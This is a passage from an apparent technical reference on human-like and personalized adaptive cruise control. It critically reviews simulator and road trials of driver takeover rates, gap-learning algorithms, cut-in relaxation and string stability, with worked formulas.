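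The four drivers had a foot on a pedal for 18.5%, 17.4%, 12.0% and 33.5% of the trip with the IDM, and for 3.5%, 1.5%, 1.6% and 2.2% with the learned tables. The fourth driver's pedal time fell the most, by 93.4%, from 67 seconds to about four. Zhao and colleagues call this a drop in takeover frequency, but they measured time and did not report the number of takeovers.

The average reduction in this trial was 89%, so the "up to" figure is not far above the typical result. The trial's weakness is its comparison, because the IDM used the same fixed settings for every driver. These are the settings from the worked example in the first section of this reference, and they give a gap of 69 metres at a steady 30 m/s. A driver who wanted 45 metres at that speed would have had to keep pressing the accelerator, because the car would drop back each time they let go. A production ACC has a button for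 adjusting the gap, but the IDM in the trial had none. The trial therefore compared a gap that roughly suited the driver with one that no driver had chosen.

The fourth driver's result supports the same conclusion. The biggest improvement came from a table learned from someone else's driving, so close imitation of the individual cannot explain it. A gap of about the right size may have been enough, and a driver can set that with a button.

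### Correcting the table during the drive

Largely the same team dealt with two of these problems in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023). They let drivers choose a headway for the comparison controller and let the learned table change during the drive. The preferred gap shrinks when the driver presses the accelerator and grows when the driver brakes.

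A press is a messy signal, so the computer processes it in four steps once the driver's foot is off the pedal:

1. It throws out very short presses, and presses that end while the car ahead is pulling away much faster.
2. It estimates the gap the driver was after. If the car ahead is going at least as fast, this is the current gap. If the car is still closing, the computer allows for the distance it will lose while slowing to the leader's speed. The team had noticed that drivers often let go before reaching the gap they want, or get there in several presses.
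3. It writes the new gap into the table at the current speed and smooths the table with a moving average, so that nearby speeds change as well.
4. It limits every entry to a minimum and a maximum time gap, in case the driver pressed by mistake or in an emergency.

Suppose the table entry for 25 m/s is 45 metres, and the driver accelerates, closes the gap to 35 metres and releases the pedal once the car matches the leader's speed. One pass of a moving average over five entries spreads the 10-metre change, lowering the entry and its two neighbours on each side by 2 metres each. The driver has to press the pedal several times before the car settles near 35 metres. If the minimum gap is one second, the entry cannot fall below 25 metres, however often the driver presses. After the trip, the computer also adds the takeovers to the driving record and retrains the reward.

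Five people with two to ten years' driving experience tested the learning controller using a gaming steering wheel and pedals. In each 300-second drive, they followed a lead car. The team had combined segments of real driving to make its speed unpredictable. In one drive, the lead car repeated a speed pattern, slowing from 30 to 5 m/s, that the driver had already followed manually. In the other, the pattern was new. The comparison controller kept a constant headway, which the driver set to 4, 3 or 1 seconds.

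| Driver | Known leader, fixed headway | Known leader, learned table with corrections | New leader, fixed headway | New leader, learned table with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 4.7% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 3.2% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 26.0% | 2.6% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 10.8% | 26.6% | 9.3% |

*Share of the drive with a foot on a pedal, from Zhao and colleagues.*

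The average reduction was 62.8%, from 20.3% of the time to 7.5%, although the abstract describes it as "up to 62.8%". Individual results ranged from a fall of about 91% to a rise of two-thirds, for driver 2 behind the new leader. The average fell by 74% when drivers had met the leader's speed pattern before and by 48% when they had not, and everyday traffic is more like the second case.

The fixed headway is again a weak baseline. All four of Honda's gap settings fall between this controller's settings of 1 and 3 seconds. At 25 m/s, a driver who likes 2 seconds had to choose between being 25 metres too close and 25 metres too far. Drivers pressed a pedal 10.7 times a minute with this controller, or about once every six seconds, while the Porsche commuters intervened about once every 100 seconds with a production system on real roads. With the full learning controller, the simulator drivers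 still pressed 4.1 times a minute, nearly seven times the commuters' rate. The task was clearly far more irritating than ordinary driving with ACC, so the percentages may not carry over to a car that people already find tolerable.

### Time, presses and trips

The simulator trials mostly report the share of time with a foot on a pedal, while road studies report takeovers per hour or per kilometre. A driver who holds the accelerator for 15 seconds twice in five minutes and one who taps it for a second 30 times both have a foot on the pedal 10% of the time, but the first takes over 0.4 times a minute and the second six times.

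Pedal time and the number of presses can move in opposite directions for the same driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gaussian Process Regression-based Real-time Framework*, by Zhao, Liao and colleagues, describes a version that replaces the moving average with Gaussian process regression. After each correction, it draws a smooth curve through the new point and a sample of old table entries. The sample includes fewer entries near the corrected speed, so the correction has most influence there. With this version, driver 2's pedal time behind the known leader fell from 12.0% to 5.5%, while presses rose from 5.3 to 9.0 a minute. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose, since many short presses may annoy the driver more and each one may disturb the cars behind.

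Averaged over all five drivers, this version cut pedal time by 70.9%, to 5.9%. The results for every controller that appears in both 2023 papers are identical to the last decimal, so this is the same trial with two more controllers rather than a second success for the approach.

A third measure is the share of trips in which the driver took over at least once. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports this measure for seven people on a test track, who told the car in words how they wanted it to drive. The reported 76.9% reduction is a fall from 36.11% of trips to 8.33%, which is consistent with 13 of 36 trips falling to 3 of 36. The measure also depends on trip length, since drivers have more chances to take over on longer trips.

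### Learning a speed for each stretch of road

Schwager and colleagues at Porsche found that the commuters they studied intervened consistently at particular places, mostly over speed. Their controller therefore learns a speed for each stretch of road and does not adjust the gap to the car ahead. The car drives a planned speed profile, the driver corrects it, and the next time the car reaches that place it uses a profile between the planned and corrected ones.

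Replaying the driver's correction exactly would not work well. On one recorded commute, the driver pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two lower speed limits in a row. The driver explained that they wanted to slow later and more smoothly. But the car began to slow again after each press, which made the speed jerky, and at one point the driver probably went faster than they wanted. Drivers also react late, so the stretch of road that annoyed them begins before they press the accelerator.

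Schwager's algorithm deals with the delay by stretching the correction backwards along the road. If the correction runs from distance d₀ to dₙ, every point d in it moves to

$$d' = d-\alpha\,(d_n-d)$$

with a stretch factor α of 0.5. Take a correction that runs from 100 to 200 metres. Its start moves to 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 metres, its midpoint moves from 150 to 125 metres, and its end stays at 200. The start can move by no more than three seconds of driving, about 67 metres at 80 km/h, and by less near sharp bends, so that a long press does not overwrite the slowing before a corner.

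Stretching can leave a jump in speed at the new start. If the car was slowing, and was doing 95 km/h at the new start at 50 metres but 90 km/h when the driver pressed the pedal, the algorithm adds 5 km/h at the start of the stretched correction and reduces this addition to zero by the end. It then averages the result with the car's planned speed and smooths the curve. Where the plan was 80 km/h and the driver did 90, the car will do 85 next time. If the driver speeds up to 90 again on each pass, the car will do 87.5 km/h and then 88.75, halving the remaining difference each time.

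When the driver changes the set speed, the car adopts the new speed without adjustment, because drivers make these changes deliberately and seldom overshoot. If the driver makes the change within four seconds of passing a new speed limit sign, the car applies the chosen speed to the whole stretch from the sign onwards.

Schwager chose the stretch factor by applying the algorithm to a set of typical corrections and judging the resulting curves by eye. No calculation can show that a profile made this way is what the driver wanted, so the test was to let people drive with the algorithm.

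### The trial with 43 drivers

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* reports that test, which was much larger than the Toyota trials. Of 46 Porsche employees who regularly use driver assistance, 43 completed it; two felt unwell and one had a technical fault. They sat in a car cockpit on a moving platform and drove 4.5 km of winding country road with no other traffic, which took about three and a half minutes. The simulator steered, so the drivers only had to think about speed.

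Each participant made two practice drives, then three drives with the ordinary system. They could intervene in the first two and did not intervene in the third. They then repeated this pattern with the learning system, which had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary system and updated its speed profile after each drive.

| | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Time under pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
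| Time under a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Time under either | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |

*Averages over 43 drivers.*

These differences are all far larger than chance would produce. Forty of the 43 drivers preferred the learning system's speed profile. Many described it as more natural and human-like, although nobody had designed it to resemble human driving. Unlike the study of commuters, this trial had the same people use both controllers, so it is better evidence that drivers like a car more when it needs less correcting.

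The fall in intervention from 54.7% to 23.0% overstates how much less the drivers had to do, because the team count a changed set speed as an intervention for as long as it lasts. If a driver adds 5 km/h at the start of a stretch that takes 45 seconds, one movement of the lever adds 45 seconds of intervention, more than a fifth of the drive. With the learning system, the extra 5 km/h is already there on the next pass, and the team count only new changes, so the same preference adds nothing. Remembering a setting is useful to a driver, but a car could do it without any of the stretching and averaging. The 46% fall in pedal time, from about 47 seconds of each drive to 25, is a fairer test of the algorithm, though some of that may also come from the remembered set speeds.

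The order of the drives is a bigger worry. Everyone used the ordinary system first, because the learning system needed their corrections. They had already driven the road five times before they tried the learning system, and may have got used to the road or tired of intervening. The team kept to one order to hold each session to an hour and so limit motion sickness and loss of concentration. A second group using only the ordinary system would have shown how much interventions fall through repetition alone.

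To avoid confusing the drivers, the team had also told them that both systems adjust to their preferences in some way. Drivers who believe the car is learning have a reason to correct behavior they would normally tolerate. The ordinary system did not learn, so these drivers would have kept correcting it in vain, which would inflate its intervention rate.

The trial also had no car to follow, so it provides little direct evidence about human-like following. A learned speed profile can be reused at the same place, but the right gap depends on the traffic at the time, and a correction made behind one lorry may be wrong behind the next. Zhao and colleagues' table avoids this problem by storing gaps by speed, but it ignores where the driver is.

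### A car that changes without saying why

Drivers' most common complaint about Porsche's learning system was that it did not explain its choice of speed. The display could show a limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something the driver had done earlier. Drivers wanted an icon or a line of text to tell them why. The team warn that customers may feel unsafe if they do not understand what the car is doing. Six of the 43 drivers gave the learning system a lower general rating than the ordinary one. Several of them said the lack of explanation was the main reason, although they preferred the learning system's speed. The lack of explanation may also be why general satisfaction rose only about half as much as satisfaction with the speed profile.

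The system also treated every press as a preference, even accidental ones, and the drivers affected found the results irritating and hard to undo. The averaging probably made this worse. If a slip turns 80 km/h into 85, a driver who corrects it to 80 on the next pass gets 82.5 on the pass after that, and 81.25 after correcting it again.

On the road, the system would need to sort pedal presses before learning from them. Schwager trained classifiers on 3,195 pedal interventions from the commutes to tell presses worth learning from, such as speeding up on a straight road, from others, such as braking for a red light. The best classifier scored 92.1% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A crude rule that learns from every accelerator press and ignores every brake press scored 75.1%. The test used the same 17 drivers who supplied the training data, so it is unclear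 how well the classifier would work for other drivers. Schwager's second safeguard is to change the profile only where the driver has intervened on several passes, which would filter out most slips.

The classifier recognised more than 90% of the accelerator presses worth learning from, but only between half and three-quarters of the equivalent brake presses. It tended to misclassify the remaining brake presses as reactions to traffic. A car that learned this way would miss a larger share of requests to go slower than of requests to go faster, so over months of commuting it could end up driving faster than its driver wants.

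### Copying against correcting

Zhao and colleagues' 2023 trial is the only one here that compares copying and correcting with the same drivers. Counting the Gaussian process version, it covers six controllers.

| Controller | Pedal time, known leader | Pedal time, new leader | Presses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed headway | 23.5% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Fixed headway, corrected (moving average) | 8.3% | 8.0% | 6.3 |
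| Fixed headway, corrected (Gaussian process) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| Copied table | 14.6% | 14.4% | 6.4 |
| Copied table, corrected (moving average) | 6.1% | 9.0% | 4.1 |
| Copied table, corrected (Gaussian process) | 4.7% | 7.1% | 4.3 |

*Averages over five drivers, calculated from the two papers' results.*

Copying the driver's manual driving alone cut pedal time by 28%. Correcting the controller during the drive alone, starting from a headway the driver chose from three, cut it by 60% with the moving average. Combining the two gave the lowest pedal time overall, but behind the new leader the moving-average version did slightly better without the copied table. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from adjusting to the driver during the drive, and that the manual recordings mainly provide a better starting point. This agrees with the preference experiments, in which many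 people did not want the car to drive the way they do.

The same copying method had cut pedal time by 89% in the 2022 trial. With the comparison controllers, pedal time was roughly 20% in both trials, so the difference lies in how drivers reacted to the copies. The lead cars in the 2023 trial were designed to be unpredictable and covered a wide range of speeds. A gap table doesn't specify how to respond when the car ahead changes speed, which may be why it did worse in that trial. But one trial had only four drivers and the other only five, so the difference could also come from the drivers themselves.

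Results for individual drivers differed from the averages. For driver 1, the copied table did worse than the fixed headway behind both leaders, and corrections solved the problem. For driver 2, the copied table worked well, at 4.1% and 5.6% of the time, but adding moving-average corrections roughly doubled both figures. Driver 2's table was apparently about right, and the controller may have treated passing reactions to traffic as lasting preferences. Learning more slowly once the driver has mostly stopped intervening could help prevent this, but neither paper tests that.

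Corrections have their own bias, because a driver who presses the accelerator is often compensating for something the car has just done. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) recorded one driver overtaking on a French motorway in a Renault. On one trip the driver drove manually, and on another ACC controlled the speed unless the driver overrode it. The team classed the acceleration during each overtake as strong, moderate or nearly flat. It was strong or moderate in 27 of 88 manual overtakes and in 49 of 52 overrides.

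Part of that contrast comes from selection, since the data exclude overtakes in which the driver accepted what the ACC did. But the driver tended to override when the car was slow, close behind another vehicle and well below its target speed, and so had to recover lost speed. Someone driving manually would often have started earlier and needed to accelerate less. A controller that copied the override would therefore reproduce the recovery, when the driver wanted to avoid needing one. Schwager's stretching and averaging are an attempt to correct for this.

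Xu and colleagues train their controller on both the manual overtakes and the overrides. In offline tests, its predicted accelerations started earlier than the ACC's and peaked lower than the driver's overrides. Both differences are in the right direction, but the results cover only one person. The team have begun a simulator study in which a driver can react to the controller, but no such trial is finished yet.

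## Human-like following tested in real cars

Drivers in a simulator know they cannot crash, so human-like following also needs testing on the road. Engineers have built controllers from recorded human driving since the 2000s and have tried several in real cars. They have mostly checked whether the car moved as intended, and hardly anyone has counted how often drivers took over.

### Gaps and braking taken from driving records

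Some of the earliest work came from South Korea. Yi and Han (2005), in *A Vehicle Stop-and-Go Control Strategy based on Human Drivers Driving Characteristics*, based a controller on the driving of 125 people. Moon and Yi (2008), in *Human driving data-based design of a vehicle adaptive cruise control algorithm*, argued that drivers will accept ACC only if engineers design it from an analysis of how people drive. Moon, Yi and Moon, in *Design, Tuning and Evaluation of Integrated ACC/CA Systems*, describe the method for a system that combines ACC with emergency braking.

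In their records of manual driving, 98% of accelerations fell between −2.17 and 1.77 m/s². The controller may therefore brake at up to 2 m/s² in ordinary following, at up to 4 when the situation is more pressing, and at up to 8 in an emergency. Two measures decide which limit applies. One is looming, and the other is a warning index:

$$x = \frac{c-d_{br}}{d_w-d_{br}}$$

Here c is the gap, d_br the distance at which the car has to brake hard, and d_w the distance at which the driver should get a warning. Both distances depend on the two cars' speeds and the grip of the road. If d_br is 15 metres and d_w is 40, a gap of 46 metres gives an index of 1.24.

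The team set the thresholds at the values that best separated hard braking from other driving. Drivers tended to brake harder than 2 m/s² once the index fell below 1.19 or looming rose above 0.21 per second. For braking harder than 4 m/s², the values were 0.81 and 0.49. In the first section's example, a car doing 25 m/s was 46 metres behind a leader that had slowed to 20 m/s, so looming was 0.11 per second and the index was 1.24. This controller would stay in its gentlest mode and brake at no more than 2 m/s², compared with 2.7 m/s² for the IDM. The data came from experienced drivers and included 62 hard-braking tests, so the upper thresholds partly reflect staged events.

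The desired gap is a standstill distance plus a time gap multiplied by the speed of the car ahead. The following car can estimate the standstill distance and time gap during manual driving. Suppose a driver settles 34 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s and 42 metres behind one doing 25 m/s. The straight line through those points gives a time gap of 1.6 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres, and each new reading shifts the line slightly. Zhang, Wang and Li, at Tsinghua University, used a similar method, with more weight on recent readings, in an ACC prototype that they ran on a test-bed.

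Moon and colleagues simulated their controller following a slower car from a recording of a person driving on a city highway, and found that its speeds, gaps and accelerations were similar to the person's. They then tested the controller in a Hyundai Azera travelling at 70 km/h, with a car doing 30 km/h cutting in about 30 metres ahead. The Azera braked at up to 6 m/s² and avoided a collision. Steady braking of about 2.1 m/s² would have been just enough, so the car kept a good margin, but the team did not compare its response with a person's. They inferred from the similarity to human driving that the system would feel natural, and did not report asking anyone who rode in the car.

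### Ignoring what a driver would not notice

ACC corrects every speed difference its radar can measure, while people miss small ones. Rainer Wiedemann built a car-following model on this limit of human perception, and the traffic simulator VISSIM uses a version of it. In the model, a driver reacts to the car ahead only when the speed difference crosses a perception threshold, which rises with distance. Speed and gap drift until then. A driver who notices the gap closing slows down, usually a little too much, so the gap grows until the driver notices and speeds up.

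A British research project turned this model into a controller. The researchers first fitted the model to the driving of eight people who followed a slow bus in a large moving simulator, on copies of English country and village roads. The typical driver's speed stayed within about 2 m/s of the bus's, but the gap varied over a range of about 42 metres. The controller lets the car drift within such a range and corrects gently near the limits.

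The fitted model matched drivers' speeds much better than their gaps. Its typical error was 13% to 30% for speed, depending on the drive, and 35% to 64% for the gap. The median time gap was about 3 seconds, probably because people had little reason to stay close to a bus they could not overtake. A controller copied from human driving is human-like only on the kind of road where engineers recorded the driving. On a motorway, the same setting would put a car doing 25 m/s about 79 metres behind its leader, and the drivers near Munich already found their ACC slow to close up.

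The project tested the controller only in computer simulations, behind lead cars that held a steady speed or kept changing it. The simulated car approached, settled and drifted as the human drivers had, but more smoothly. Its designers considered this an advantage, and passengers might agree, although it made the car less human-like.

### Taking time over a cut-in

When another car moves into the gap ahead, people usually tolerate the short distance and restore their normal one over 20 to 30 seconds. Traffic researchers call this relaxation. Zhou and Laval, in *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control*, added it to openpilot, the open-source system whose recordings Wang and Zhou also used. Openpilot's ordinary ACC sets a target speed from the leader's speed and the gap:

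$$v_{target} = v_{lead} + k\,(s - s_{des}), \qquad s_{des} = \tau\, v_{lead} + \delta$$

Here s is the gap, τ is the time gap and δ is a standstill distance. (The paper prints the terms in the bracket in reverse order, which would make the car speed up when it was too close.) After a cut-in, the formula uses the new gap directly.

Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead of an ACC car, with both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Zhou and Laval's simulations use a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a k of 1.33 per second. With these settings, and leaving out the standstill distance, the desired gap is 37.5 metres and the target speed drops to under 2 m/s. The car cannot slow that fast, so it brakes at its limit, about 1.8 m/s² in the simulations, for more than three seconds and slows to about 18 m/s (65 km/h).

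With relaxation, the desired time gap starts at the actual one and grows:

$$\tau(t) = \max\left\{\tau_{init},\ \tau_{min} + \frac{e}{T_m}(\tau-\tau_{min})\right\}$$

Here e is the time since the cut-in, T_m is 20 seconds, and τ_min, the shortest gap the car will accept, is 0.5 seconds. In the example, τ_init is 0.8 seconds, which the second term takes six seconds to reach. Until then, the car matches the leader's speed. After that, the desired gap grows by 1.25 metres every second, so the car only has to travel about 4.5 km/h slower than the leader until it has regained its usual distance. If a car cuts in closer than 0.5 seconds, the system brakes at once.

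The drawback is that the relaxed ACC stays close to the car ahead for longer. In the example, the ordinary ACC regains about 12 metres in less than four seconds, while the relaxed one is still 20 metres behind after six. If the leader then braked to a stop at 4 m/s², an ACC that can brake at 3 m/s², like the BMW's near Munich, would stop in time from 37.5 metres, but from 20 metres the driver would have to brake harder, even if the ACC reacted instantly. Zhou and Laval suggest allowing the car to brake harder, and report a road test in which a higher limit kept it safe although the gap started at less than 10 metres.

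Zhou and Laval tried the system on open roads in a 2019 Honda Civic, using the car's own radar and ACC hardware. The timer restarted correctly at each new leader, and the car followed the planned speeds, so carmakers could add relaxation without new sensors. The two examples they describe show little about its benefits. In the first, a car cut in, but the new gap was already close to the normal one, so relaxation barely changed the plan and the target speed still dropped sharply. In the second, the Civic changed lanes and ended up close behind another car. It hardly slowed, partly because the new leader was faster, which would have reduced ordinary ACC's braking too. Zhou and Laval compared their system with ordinary ACC only in simulation, where the car with relaxation lost less speed. A later version, *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change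 Disruptions* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), also looks mainly at the effects on traffic.

Nobody counted takeovers in the Civic. Relaxation would probably prevent some, since a driver whose car brakes for no visible reason may well press the accelerator. It would not help with the most dangerous cut-ins, where a human driver would brake hard too. At 15 metres, for example, a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds means the new leader is more than 10 m/s slower. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024), which proposes an ACC that defends its right of way, focuses on cut-ins below that 1.5-second threshold. It reports that they make up as much as 20.6% of cut-ins in Shanghai, and cites earlier work that put the ACC disengagement rate in such cases at around 40%.

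### Regenerative braking that learns from the pedals

Electric cars can slow down by using the motor as a generator, and some adjust this regenerative braking to the car ahead. Drivers usually choose from a few fixed levels. Oak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Personalized Car-Following Control With Online Parameter Adaptation*, replaced the levels with a desired gap that the car learns:

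$$d_{des} = d_s + \tau v + b\,\Delta v^2$$

Here v is the car's speed, Δv is the closing speed, and d_s is the minimum distance, fixed at 10 metres in their simulations. The last term captures how early a driver likes to slow. Zhao and colleagues' table of preferred gaps left this out. At 20 m/s, with τ at 0.7 seconds, a closing speed of 5 m/s and b at 0.5, the desired gap is 36.5 metres. Raising b to 1.1 increases the gap to 51.5 metres, so the car starts to slow 15 metres earlier on the same approach.

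The car learns τ and b from the driver's interventions. If the driver brakes and then holds the pedal steady, the car takes the current gap as the one the driver wants. If the driver accelerates, it takes the gap when the driver releases the pedal. The system adjusts b when the closing speed is large compared with the car's own speed, and τ otherwise. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that compares the gap the formula gives with the driver's and changes the parameter by a fraction of the difference. In one computer test, b started at 0.5 and reached 1.13 after three corrections, against a true value of 1.1.

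Oak and colleagues got their main result from a simulated driver with a preferred τ and b, which pressed a pedal whenever the car's gap differed from the gap it preferred. After the car had learned, braking fell by about 35% when it had adjusted τ and by about 50% when it had adjusted b. In two accelerator tests, pedal use fell by about 50% and 88%. These figures measure pedal use, not the number of takeovers. The simulated driver also chose its gap with the same formula the car was fitting, so the test could show that the filter finds the right values of τ and b, but not that the formula describes real people. The lead car was also easy to follow, since it took 100 seconds to slow from 60 to 5 km/h, or about 0.15 m/s².

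Oak and colleagues then ran the algorithm on a control unit in a real car, mainly to check that it worked in real time with little computing power. It did, which matters because carmakers could not easily fit larger learning systems into such units. Learning reduced the difference between the car's gap and the driver's preferred gap from more than 15 metres to less than 1 metre. In a blind test, all five drivers found the system more comfortable with learning than without it. This is encouraging, but the team give no details of how they ran the comparison, and they did not count interventions on the road.

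### Counts from systems trained on driving data

Most of these controllers have only a few adjustable parameters. Since the early 2020s, some systems have instead used large neural networks trained on recordings of people driving. Thousands of people use one of these systems, openpilot, so it is a likely source of evidence about takeovers.

comma.ai's openpilot uses learned steering by default. Learned speed control came later. The release note *openpilot 0.9.0* describes an "experimental mode" in which the car drives at the speed its network predicts a person would choose, including slowing for bends and stopping at traffic lights. *openpilot 0.10* still lists this mode as experimental, and comma.ai plans to make it standard in version 1.0. Until then, drivers can choose between learned speed control and openpilot's conventional ACC in the same car.

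Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at comma.ai published two months of usage data from 500 openpilot users in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. They compared two steering networks, one of them trained in a simulator that was itself a neural network. Drivers used openpilot for 28% of their driving time with one network and 30% with the other, and for 48% and 52% of the distance. These figures imply that they drove about two and a half times as fast with openpilot on as with it off, so they mostly used it on faster roads. The comparison did not test car-following, because conventional ACC controlled the gap in both cases. Goff and colleagues chose time and distance as their main measure because drivers of a Level 2 system are expected to switch it off often, but time and distance do not show how often drivers took over.

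According to *openpilot 0.11*, earlier networks did not reliably choose reasonable motorway speeds, because their training simulator could handle only small changes in speed. The new network trained in a simulator without that limit, and users of the nightly test version then chose experimental mode more often than ACC. This is the closest thing to a comparison of drivers' preferences for human-like and ordinary speed control in production cars. But these users install test software as a hobby, and may prefer experimental mode because it stops at traffic lights. The release note does not give takeover rates for either mode.

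*EponaX* (2026) reports intervention rates for a research car with a learned driving system, which covered about 240 km in Shanghai by driving three laps of each of four loops. On three of the loops, the rate was 3.3 to 3.4 interventions per 100 km. If the loops were about equally long, each of those rates represents only two interventions, which could occur by chance whether the true rate was 1 or 10 per 100 km. The system's developers counted the interventions themselves, and the published rates do not separate interventions prompted by driving mistakes from those prompted by driver preference.

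The Porsche commuters intervened about 77 times per 100 km and the BMW drivers near Munich took over about 40 times, but these rates don't show that the Shanghai system is more than ten times better. The commuters intervened freely to suit their tastes, while someone testing a prototype usually leaves it alone unless something is going wrong. The routes, traffic and cars also differed.

Official records don't fill the gap. The California DMV publishes disengagement reports from companies that test automated cars, covering more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The reports exclude systems below Level 3, including the supervised systems that private owners use, such as openpilot. The department also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

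### Spoken wishes in a real car

The experiments that compared takeovers in real cars adjusted the driving to people's stated preferences. Cui and colleagues' trial in a Lexus, described in the previous section, used a vision-language model, which interprets camera images and speech. The model turned each request into settings for how strongly the car corrects errors in speed and steering. People could ask for a more human driving style, but the system had no record of how they themselves followed other cars.

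*LLM4AD* (2024) describes a similar system, Talk2Drive, which passes the driver's words to the language model GPT-4. Takeover rates fell by at least 56.3% in every driving scenario, and to zero in some. This held for both cautious and aggressive drivers. The rate was 0.07 when the system also remembered earlier requests, and 0.14 to 0.29 when it didn't. Those rates would fit one takeover in 14 trips with the memory and two to four in 14 without it, so the evidence that the memory helps comes from very few takeovers.

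These trials show that a real car can reduce takeovers by adapting to its driver. But the driver had asked for the change and knew it was coming, so the trials cannot show that human-like following would have the same effect. A driver who has just told an automated car to go faster has less reason to press the accelerator, and perhaps more reason to wait and see whether the car speeds up.

### What a road trial would need

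No published road trial appears to have compared how often the same drivers took over from a human-like ACC and an ordinary one. Such a trial would need at least three controllers in the same car. The first would be an ordinary ACC set to each driver's preferred gap, because a poorly chosen gap inflated the baseline in the simulator trials. The second would be the human-like controller, with the same average gap. The third would brake as early and gently as the human-like controller without being fitted to human driving, to test whether resembling a human driver has any further benefit.

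Drivers should not know which controller is on, and the order of the controllers should vary between drivers, unlike in the Porsche simulator. Each person would drive the same stretch at the same time of day, on several days with each controller. Because traffic differs from drive to drive, the researchers could hire a lead car for some drives and a second car to cut in at set points. They would have to log accelerator overrides separately from braking, record changes to the gap and the set speed, and ask drivers for their reasons. People who do not know which controller was on should decide which takeovers were voluntary.

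The number of drivers a trial needs depends heavily on the expected size of the effect. The Munich drivers each took over about 14 times in 35.5 km. If human-like following cut takeovers by 30%, a trial with about 11 drivers, each driving that distance once with each controller, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that takeovers occur independently and the benefit is the same for everyone. If it cut takeovers by 10%, the trial would need about 105 drivers. The smaller effect is more realistic to plan for, because following seems to account for only a small share of takeovers in everyday driving. Variation between drivers would raise both numbers.

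Openpilot would make the trial cheaper, because one car can run several controllers and Zhou and Laval have already written the code for relaxation. Before anyone recruits drivers, comma.ai could publish takeovers per 100 km for people who use both of its speed-control modes on the same roads. Those drivers would have chosen the mode themselves, but the figures would still show whether the difference is large enough to justify a trial.

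## Effects on traffic flow

How a car follows the one ahead also affects the drivers behind it. If it leaves a longer gap, fewer cars can use the lane each hour. If it overreacts when the car ahead slows, the slowdown grows as it passes back, and drivers further back may have to stop. The usual objection to human-like following is that people amplify slowdowns in this way, so a car that copies them will spread stop-and-go waves.

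### What a longer gap costs

A lane's capacity depends on how much road each car takes up. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 5-metre car that keeps a 2-metre standstill gap and a time gap of 1.5 seconds needs 5 + 2 + 45 = 52 metres. A car therefore passes every 1.73 seconds, or about 2,080 an hour.

| Time gap | Road per car | Cars per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 37 m | 2,920 |
| 1.5 s | 52 m | 2,080 |
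| 2.0 s | 67 m | 1,610 |

Going from 1.5 to 2 seconds therefore reduces the lane's capacity by more than a fifth if every car does it. By the same arithmetic, the shortest and longest settings in Honda's manual, 1.2 and 2.4 seconds, allow about 2,510 and 1,370 cars an hour. The loss is smaller when only some cars keep the longer gap. If one car in five keeps 2 seconds and the rest keep 1.5, the average car needs 55 metres of lane and the lane carries about 1,960 cars an hour, about 5% fewer than if every car kept 1.5 seconds.

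Reduced lane capacity matters only when the lane is nearly full, but that is also when people use ACC to get through traffic. In Shah and colleagues' simulator, people chose a longer headway for the automated car than they kept when driving themselves. A controller that gives drivers the gap they prefer could therefore reduce capacity more than one that copies their driving.

### How to test for string stability

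Small differences in how cars respond compound quickly along a line of traffic. If each car makes a disturbance 10% larger, the disturbance is 2.6 times as large after ten cars and nearly 11 times as large after 25. At that rate, if one driver slows by 1 m/s, the driver 25 cars back slows by almost 11 m/s.

If the leader slows by 2 m/s, a follower with a time gap of 1.5 seconds needs 3 metres less space at the new speed, so the gap can shrink by that much as the follower slows. If the follower reacts late or gently and the gap shrinks further, it has to drive slower than the leader for a while to get the space back. The car behind the follower then has to respond to a bigger slowdown than the original 2 m/s.

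To turn this into a test, Gunter and colleagues describe an ACC car with a simple rule:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=k_1\,(s-\eta-t_h v)+k_2\,(v_{lead}-v)$$

Here s is the gap, η the standstill gap and t_h the time gap the car aims for. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. If the leader's speed swings gently up and down, the follower's speed swings at the same rate but by a different amount. Leaving out delays, the ratio of the two swings is

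$$|\Gamma(\omega)|=\sqrt{\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\,\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+(k_2+k_1t_h)^2\,\omega^2}}$$

where ω is 2π divided by the time one full swing takes. The car is string stable if this ratio never exceeds 1, however fast or slow the swing. With some algebra, that condition becomes

$$k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h\ \ge\ 2$$

In tests by Gunter and colleagues, one production car on its shortest gap setting had a k₁ (response to gap error) of 0.052, a k₂ (response to speed difference) of 0.338 and a time gap τ of 0.82 seconds. These values give k₁τ² + 2k₂τ = 0.59, far below the 2 needed to keep speed disturbances from growing as they pass back through a line of such cars.

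A controller can pass the test by reacting more strongly to speed differences or by keeping a longer gap. With a k₁ of 0.05 and a k₂ of 0.3, the time gap would need to be 2.7 seconds, which would cut capacity at 30 m/s to about 1,220 cars an hour. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, k₂ would need to be about 0.63, roughly two to five times that of the tested cars. Such a car would respond to small changes in the leader's speed about twice as strongly as one with a k₂ of 0.3, which passengers may dislike.

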